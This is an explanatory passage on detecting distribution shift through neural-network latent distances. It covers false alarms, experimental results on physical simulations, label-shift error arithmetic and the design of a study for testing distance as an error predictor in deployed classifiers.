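Very safe conditions can also cause false alarms. To decide whether the error rate exceeds a limit α, the test compares the new latent vectors with a mixture of old ones whose error rate is α/2. If the limit is 10%, the mixture has an error rate of 5%, and the test accepts new data that differ from it no more than data with an error rate of 0% or 10% would. Data with no errors are therefore at the edge of the accepted range, where a harmless drift in the wrong direction can trigger an alarm.

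The method worked well when its assumption was roughly true. Its false alarm rate was 10% to 14% on a spring, a pendulum and a simulated power grid, against a target of 10%. It missed at most 2% of the dangerous shifts used in the comparison. A test on the raw conditions, without the learned latent space, gave false alarms for every harmless shift of the spring and pendulum. For the power grid, though, the researchers changed only the proportion of unstable cases, so the assumption was true by design.

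They also measured the drift in the spring experiment, where simulation gave them the true outcomes. Under two harmless shifts, the drift averaged less than 0.8 times the radius of the accepted range. When they increased the typical force on the spring, the drift among dangerous cases reached 9 to 20 times that radius, and the test raised alarms too early. Operators can't measure this drift during use because they don't observe the true outcomes. Where feasible, Zheng and colleagues recommend simulating the new conditions and counting the dangerous outcomes. For a classifier, the equivalent is to label a random sample of operational inputs.

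For classifiers, a related assumption may be more realistic under label shift, when only the proportions of the classes change. Each class's latent distribution and error rate then stay the same. Suppose rust makes up 10% of leaf photographs in one year and 40% in the next. If the network misclassifies 20% of rusted leaves and 2% of the others, its overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 9.2%. A monitor could predict this rise by estimating the new proportions from unlabelled latent vectors, if the classes' latent distributions differ enough to tell the mixtures apart.

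A new camera or a natural background would break this assumption, because it changes how each disease looks. The radar images also contradict the alternative assumption that inputs at the same latent distance always have the same risk of error, at least when inputs are simply divided into flagged and unflagged. Network A was right on 52% of the flagged real images and 98% of the flagged simulated ones.

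### Testing all three uses in operation

Neither of the two main studies used data from a system in operation, and neither reports how well confidence ranked the same errors. A more decisive study would test a deployed classifier on many batches of inputs from different sites and periods. Researchers would label a random sample from each batch and run several separately trained networks on the same inputs. They would fix the layer, the value of k and the threshold in advance, because choosing the best combination afterwards would overstate how well distance predicts errors.

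The number of batches matters more than the number of inputs when testing whether distance can be used to compare a network's accuracy across datasets. A million labelled images from four hospitals would give a precise estimate of the network's accuracy at each hospital, but only four points for relating accuracy to distance. With 30 batches, a correlation would need to be about 0.36 or more to be distinguishable from chance. If the network's error rate is about 10%, labelling 500 inputs per batch, or 15,000 in total, would estimate its accuracy on each batch with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The batches should include harmless changes, such as a better camera, as well as harmful ones.

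The researchers could use the earlier batches to fit two models of accuracy, one based on average confidence alone and one that adds latent distance, and test both on the later batches. For single inputs, they would compare the AUCs of confidence and distance for predicting errors, first within each batch and then across all batches combined. For networks, they would check whether choosing by distance finds the most accurate network on each new batch more often than choosing by accuracy on the original test set. If distance improved only the ranking within batches, operators could use it to choose inputs for review or for weighted sampling, but they could not take a rise in average distance as evidence that accuracy had fallen.
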